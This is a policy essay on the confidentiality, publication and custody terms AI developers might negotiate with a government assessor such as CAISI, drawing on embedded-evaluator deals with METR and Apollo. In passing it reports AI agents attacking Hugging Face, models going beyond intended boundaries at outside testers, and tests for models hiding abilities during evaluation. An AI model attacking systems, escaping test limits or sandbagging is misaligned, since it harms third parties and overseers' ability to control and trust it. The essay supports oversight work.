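Because compensation can't undo a leak, a developer has to agree on most of its protections before it shares anything. The leading developers' terms with CAISI are secret. But Anthropic and OpenAI have been negotiating with private evaluators since September 2026, and enough of those terms are public to suggest what a developer would want from a government.

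### What developers have said about government testing

Developers have said little in public about the conditions they want. When Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models, Microsoft praised the center's expertise, Google declined to comment further and xAI did not reply (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also reviewed a draft of the White House's testing framework and sent joint feedback. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that they asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a model to different users and compares the results, which would be impractical if every version needed a 30-day review. This request was about the freedom to develop models,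 so it isn't evidence of what secrecy terms the companies wanted.

Anthropic has been more explicit about what it fears. Its October filing for a stock market listing warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The filing also lists investigations, selective enforcement and bad treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic expects retaliation, but the company had already had two serious disputes with the government that year.

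Developers' willingness to grant access also seems to depend on who is asking. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says they are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. It also warns that without a common standard each developer has to negotiate alone, and that a company already in trouble with its government has little power to refuse. Developers don't agree on a standard themselves. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five large developers and found varied proposals without clear rules.

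### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies said evaluators should be free to publish their findings.

The proposed terms were stricter at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

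Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but may share it when the stakes justify doing so.

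OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has a six-week project. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. The evaluators can get unreleased models, source code and training data if their project needs them, but they can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff.

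Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now tell evaluators less. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A government assessor would want the same, along with a written promise that nobody will be fired for answering its questions.

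These contracts are only a partial guide to what developers would ask of governments. METR can embarrass a developer, but unlike a government, it can't fine the company, refuse to buy its products or stop its exports. Developers therefore have an extra reason to care what happens to a government assessor's results.

### What the government may do with the results

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from assessors' contracts, under which an assessor may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. A government could not agree to that term, because it tests models for the public's benefit. But a developer would still want some limit on how the government uses the information, since the same government also investigates companies, buys from them and controls what they export.

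A developer's lawyers would consider the risk that regulators could use CAISI's test results against their client. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on September 30. Suppose a developer advertises that its model refuses to help with weapons, and CAISI finds a wording that gets an answer 40 percent of the time. The FTC might use that figure to argue that the advertising was misleading. Nothing suggests that the FTC has asked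 CAISI for such results.

In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. An official who wanted to defend such a decision would find a list of the model's failures useful, so a developer might want its test results kept from purchasing departments. But RUSI points out that early government access can also help a company win contracts, so a developer with good results would probably want those departments to see them.

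**Export controls.** The strongest reason for concern is the June 12 order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The bureau that sends these letters is part of the Commerce Department, as is CAISI.

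The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to repair it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

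Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic had made such requests hard to refuse. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have thought the request was reasonable.

A use limit in Anthropic's agreement with CAISI would probably not have prevented the June order, because the government reportedly learned of the flaw from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A developer that wants to control how evidence reaches officials would also need terms with its business partners, and even then anyone can test a model once it is on sale.

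The main objection to use limits is that officials can't ignore evidence of danger. An agreement would be indefensible if it stopped CAISI from warning the rest of the government that a model due for release next week could teach a beginner to make a nerve agent. Amodei seems to accept this. Days before the June order, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks, as long as there are protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticism, also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily.

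Developers and governments could therefore agree on a limit with an exception for danger:

1. The assessor uses the material to measure risks and help reduce them. It does not use the model in hacking operations or pass results to officials who award contracts, unless the developer agrees.
2. If the assessor finds a serious danger to life or national security, a named senior official can send the relevant evidence to an agency with the power to act. The official has to explain the decision in writing.
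3. The developer gets the explanation and three working days to reply before the agency restricts the model. In an emergency the agency can act first and hear the developer immediately afterwards.
4. Other agencies remain free to investigate with information that they obtain independently.

The third step would have helped in June, when the two sides were arguing about the facts after the models had gone offline. But the exception has to be narrow, because officials can describe many things as a danger to national security. A developer could ask for the agreement to include examples of what would qualify, such as a working recipe for a chemical weapon, and what would not, such as an exaggerated claim in an advertisement.

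The fourth step leaves a gap that neither side can fully close. An official who knows that a certain attack worked on the unreleased model can suggest that a colleague try it on the public version, and the developer would struggle to prove where the idea came from. The developer should also ask for a signature on behalf of the whole Commerce Department, because if only CAISI signs, the export bureau may argue that it promised nothing. Even that would not bind the FTC, a separate agency with its own legal powers to demand information.

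A developer could also ask for too much protection from the consequences of test results. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized a leaked draft bill from Anthropic because it seemed to set an "enormously high bar" before the executive branch could block a model. If test results could never have consequences, a developer would have less reason to fix the problems they reveal.

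### Who controls the published report

A developer has good reasons to read a report before the public does. The assessor may have misunderstood how a safety filter works, or included a detail from which rivals could learn how the company trains its models. The developer can fix both problems if it has the right to correct facts and remove secrets. A veto would also let it block conclusions it dislikes.

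In practice, the contracts have sometimes been stricter than the companies' behavior. One of OpenAI's published excerpts requires its written approval before an assessor publishes anything. It counts the answers of unreleased models as confidential, along with whatever the assessor discovers by using those models. A safeguard-removed variant normally never reaches the public, so the results that say most about a model's dangers could stay under OpenAI's control even after the ordinary version is on sale. (In another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets.)

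METR worked under similar terms when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet in June, using a version without safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR says it did not change any conclusions or the tone. METR considers such a check "very reasonable", but warned readers not to treat its test as robust formal oversight.

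The agreements since October give evaluators more control:

| Arrangement | Who decides what to publish? | What can the evaluator say about redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, June 2026 | METR, but OpenAI could block conclusions based on private information | METR disclosed this right in its report |
| Anthropic's first tier, for narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve the report | Reuters does not mention a right to challenge them |
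| Anthropic's second and third tiers | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | It can criticize them publicly without revealing the secret |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Apollo, though OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR is in Anthropic's third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first, so it needs permission to publish. SecureBio is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after that review.

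A developer's right to remove secrets can work like a veto if the secret is the evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors. But if an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, no document records it, and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions.

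Critics worry that secrecy claims can shield a developer from scrutiny. One person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the information developers call crucial intellectual property is sometimes the same information outsiders need to judge a risk. In September, for example, Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review part of a risk report. The model, which had seen the full text, wrote that the company had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. It added that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company's own model is hardly an independent critic, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

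An evaluator may also soften a report without being told to. After METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI redacted private information from their report. The two groups stood by their findings but acknowledged that they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. CAISI is in a similar position because it also depends on developers' goodwill for access.

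Assessors can partly make up for redactions by telling readers whether the missing text matters. For a study of four developers, METR first wrote private reports, and the companies approved which private facts it could disclose. METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers therefore have to trust METR, rather than the companies, about whether the redactions matter.

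A government assessor should probably give developers 10 working days to correct facts and to point out secrets that belong to categories agreed in advance. The assessor would keep control of its conclusions. If the two sides disagreed about a redaction, a neutral person who could read the full text would decide within a few days, and the report would state what kind of information had been removed. The assessor, not the developer, should also remove dangerous details, because a developer could call an embarrassing result hazardous to keep it out of the report.

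A developer's veto over publication would do more harm in an agreement with a government than in one with a private evaluator. If METR can't publish a warning, other evaluators may still find the same problem. But few of them can match a government's expertise in nuclear or chemical weapons, so they may miss a problem that a government assessor found. A government assessor may also not want to publish at all, as CAISI's recent silence suggests. The developer should therefore ask for a copy of its own results and permission to describe them to customers.

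### Sharing, custody and staff

Developers have said less about the other terms, so most of what follows is inferred from their private contracts and from evaluators' habits.

**Onward sharing.** OpenAI's contracts forbid assessors to disclose confidential information to others. CAISI can't accept that in full, because specialists from other agencies take part in its tests. The two sides could agree on a list of organizations, each of which signs the same terms before it receives anything. The developer would want to approve additions, including contractors and foreign assessors. The assessor would insist on an exception for urgent warnings to allies, because the same weapons method could be used against them.

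Developers prefer to keep the model on their own machines, but assessors object that the developer may then see their test questions. OpenAI says it has offered some assessors zero-data retention, meaning it does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Reuters also reports a proposal for the developer's employees to observe embedded evaluators while they work. This might catch someone copying files, but it would also reveal the evaluators' methods and make private conversations with staff almost impossible. A log of who opened which file would be less intrusive.

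**Vetting and later employment.** A developer would want background checks on evaluators and a rule against them moving straight to a competitor. The measures under discussion in October would stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. METR's team at Anthropic is separate from METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

METR's internal rules show how much a careful evaluator can do to protect developers' information without a contract. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on a project can read the model's answers. New staff practice deflecting questions, because even saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal which models METR does have. METR also warns staff about betting on public prediction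 markets when they may have inside knowledge of the subject. A government assessor could extend that warning to trading shares in the companies it tests.

Restrictions on later employment would make it harder for the assessor to recruit. The people who can inspect an advanced model often come from the developers and may want to go back, so many would not apply if CAISI barred them from the industry for two years afterwards. Past employment can also cause problems. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to the Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. He had given up Anthropic shares to take the job.

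Private contractors have their own commercial ties. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. An open letter on minimum conditions for such work, signed by more than 200 researchers, argues that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Rival developers should want the same rule for a government's contractors, since a contractor that earns money from one developer has a reason to be harder on the others.

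### Records requests, deletion, breaches and liability

OpenAI's contracts allow an assessor to disclose information when a law or court requires it. The assessor has to try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the case. A government assessor could accept similar wording. The Commerce Department already gives notice of FOIA requests, and the assessor could do the same for subpoenas from private litigants. It couldn't promise to withhold records from Congress, but it could promise to tell the developer about a congressional request when allowed.

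Deletion is harder for a government than for a private firm. Federal agencies can destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, and investigators may need the test transcripts if the model later causes harm. A sensible agreement would require the agency to delete passwords and any copies of the weights when the test ends, but keep transcripts in encrypted storage for a fixed period. A signed certificate of deletion records a promise to delete a file but doesn't prove that no other copy exists. If the file was always encrypted, a record that the only key has been destroyed is better evidence.

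Evaluators have security incidents. METR (2026) reported on August 31 that thieves had stolen one of its access keys in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits, though the key gave access only to public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR may have told developers privately before publishing, but a contract should specify when the evaluator must tell them.

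The notice clause also has to cover models that get out of a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries at two outside testers, some of whose tests used lowered safeguards. Anthropic has since imposed new requirements on outside organizations that do high-risk testing, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. A developer would want to be told within 24 hours of the first suspicion. The assessor might prefer to investigate first, and an intelligence agency might not want to reveal that it had noticed a spy. The parties could agree on an immediate warning with few details and a full report later.

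A developer would want a written promise of payment if secrecy is breached, because a promise of secrecy alone may not entitle it to damages. Federal agencies generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so the government can't offer unlimited cover, and a capped amount is more realistic. The right to suspend access after a breach may be more valuable to the developer, because it takes effect immediately and doesn't require a lawsuit.

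### Remote testing of a safeguard-removed variant

Suppose CAISI wants to ask an unreleased model about chemical weapons for 30 days. The developer provides a variant without refusals and keeps it on its own servers. The company's trade secrets are fairly safe in such a test, so the terms mainly have to guard against a stolen password or transcript. A fair agreement might look like this:

| Term | Clause | Reason |
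|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | CAISI measures the danger and helps to repair flaws. It can pass on evidence of serious danger under the procedure described above | The government must be able to act on a real threat |
| Onward sharing | Named specialists at listed agencies can read transcripts. Allied assessors get scores if they accept the same terms, and urgent warnings in any case | Chemistry experts often work elsewhere in government |
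| Custody | The model stays with the developer, which stores no prompts or answers. It logs only who connected, when, and how much text they exchanged | The log can reveal a stolen password without revealing the questions |
| Staff | Each evaluator passes a background check and has a personal account with a physical security key. There is no ban on later jobs | Evaluators see few trade secrets |
| Records requests | CAISI tells the developer within two working days and checks the records for dangerous content itself | The developer may not care about a hazard that costs it nothing |
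| Publication | The developer has 10 working days to correct facts and identify secrets. CAISI withholds the details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it | The developer gets no veto |
| Retention | Accounts close on day 30. CAISI keeps encrypted transcripts for two years, and the developer keeps the tested version for as long | Investigators can repeat the test if something goes wrong |
| Breach | Each side warns the other within 24 hours. The developer can close all the accounts immediately | Speed matters more than a complete explanation |
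| Liability | The developer can suspend the test. CAISI pays for proven commercial losses up to a fixed limit | Most of the harm would fall on the public, which this agreement can't compensate |

The custody clause may be the hardest to negotiate. After this year's incidents, a developer will want to watch what its most dangerous variant is doing, and a log of connections won't show that someone is designing a weapon. CAISI could run its own monitoring program and let an inspector both sides trust check that it works.

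### Inspection of weights and internal states

Now suppose CAISI wants to find out whether the same model hides abilities during tests. It needs to read and change the model's internal states, which could reveal the architecture. Evaluators have come closer to this in the past few months. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four partners, will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, although mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic still withholds its architecture even from METR. A government inspection would therefore need stricter terms:

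| Term | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | CAISI can reuse its own inspection methods elsewhere, but not what it learns about the model's design | Inspectors need to improve from one test to the next |
| Onward sharing | Raw measurements stay within the team, and other agencies get conclusions | Few people need to know the architecture |
| Custody | The work takes place in an enclave at a site both sides accept. No more than one million characters can leave, after a neutral reviewer has read them | The developer would learn CAISI's methods if it did the review |
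| Staff | The team inspects one developer at a time. Members wait 12 months before they inspect or join a rival | They can't forget what they have seen |
| Records requests | CAISI gives the same notice as in a remote test and marks its notes as containing the developer's secrets | Notes may be agency records even if the measurements are not |
| Publication | CAISI controls its conclusions. The neutral reviewer settles disputes about design details within five working days | Evidence and trade secrets will often overlap |
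| Retention | The enclave destroys its keys. The developer keeps the weights and measurements for two years, and CAISI keeps a fingerprint of the files | CAISI can check later that nobody has changed them |
| Breach | The enclave shuts down at the first sign of trouble, and the host tells both sides | The host will often notice first |
| Liability | CAISI promises payment up to a higher limit, and any contractor carries insurance | A leak could cost the developer its technical lead |

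One million characters is about 170,000 words of English, so a few reviewers could read everything within a week. It is also one megabyte, which is one millionth the size of the weights of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. The limit therefore prevents anyone from stealing the weights through this channel, and the human reviewers look for secrets short enough to fit in a paragraph.

The staffing clause would be expensive. METR has six people at Anthropic, and if CAISI sent a separate team of that size to each of its five developers, it would need 30 inspectors. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would use $7.5 million of CAISI's $10 million budget, not counting pay for anyone waiting out the 12 months. A single team could inspect the developers in turn, but the waiting period would limit it to about one a year, and a model might be obsolete before the team reached it. A shorter wait,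 or a team that never sees the most valuable design details, would cost less but give developers less protection.
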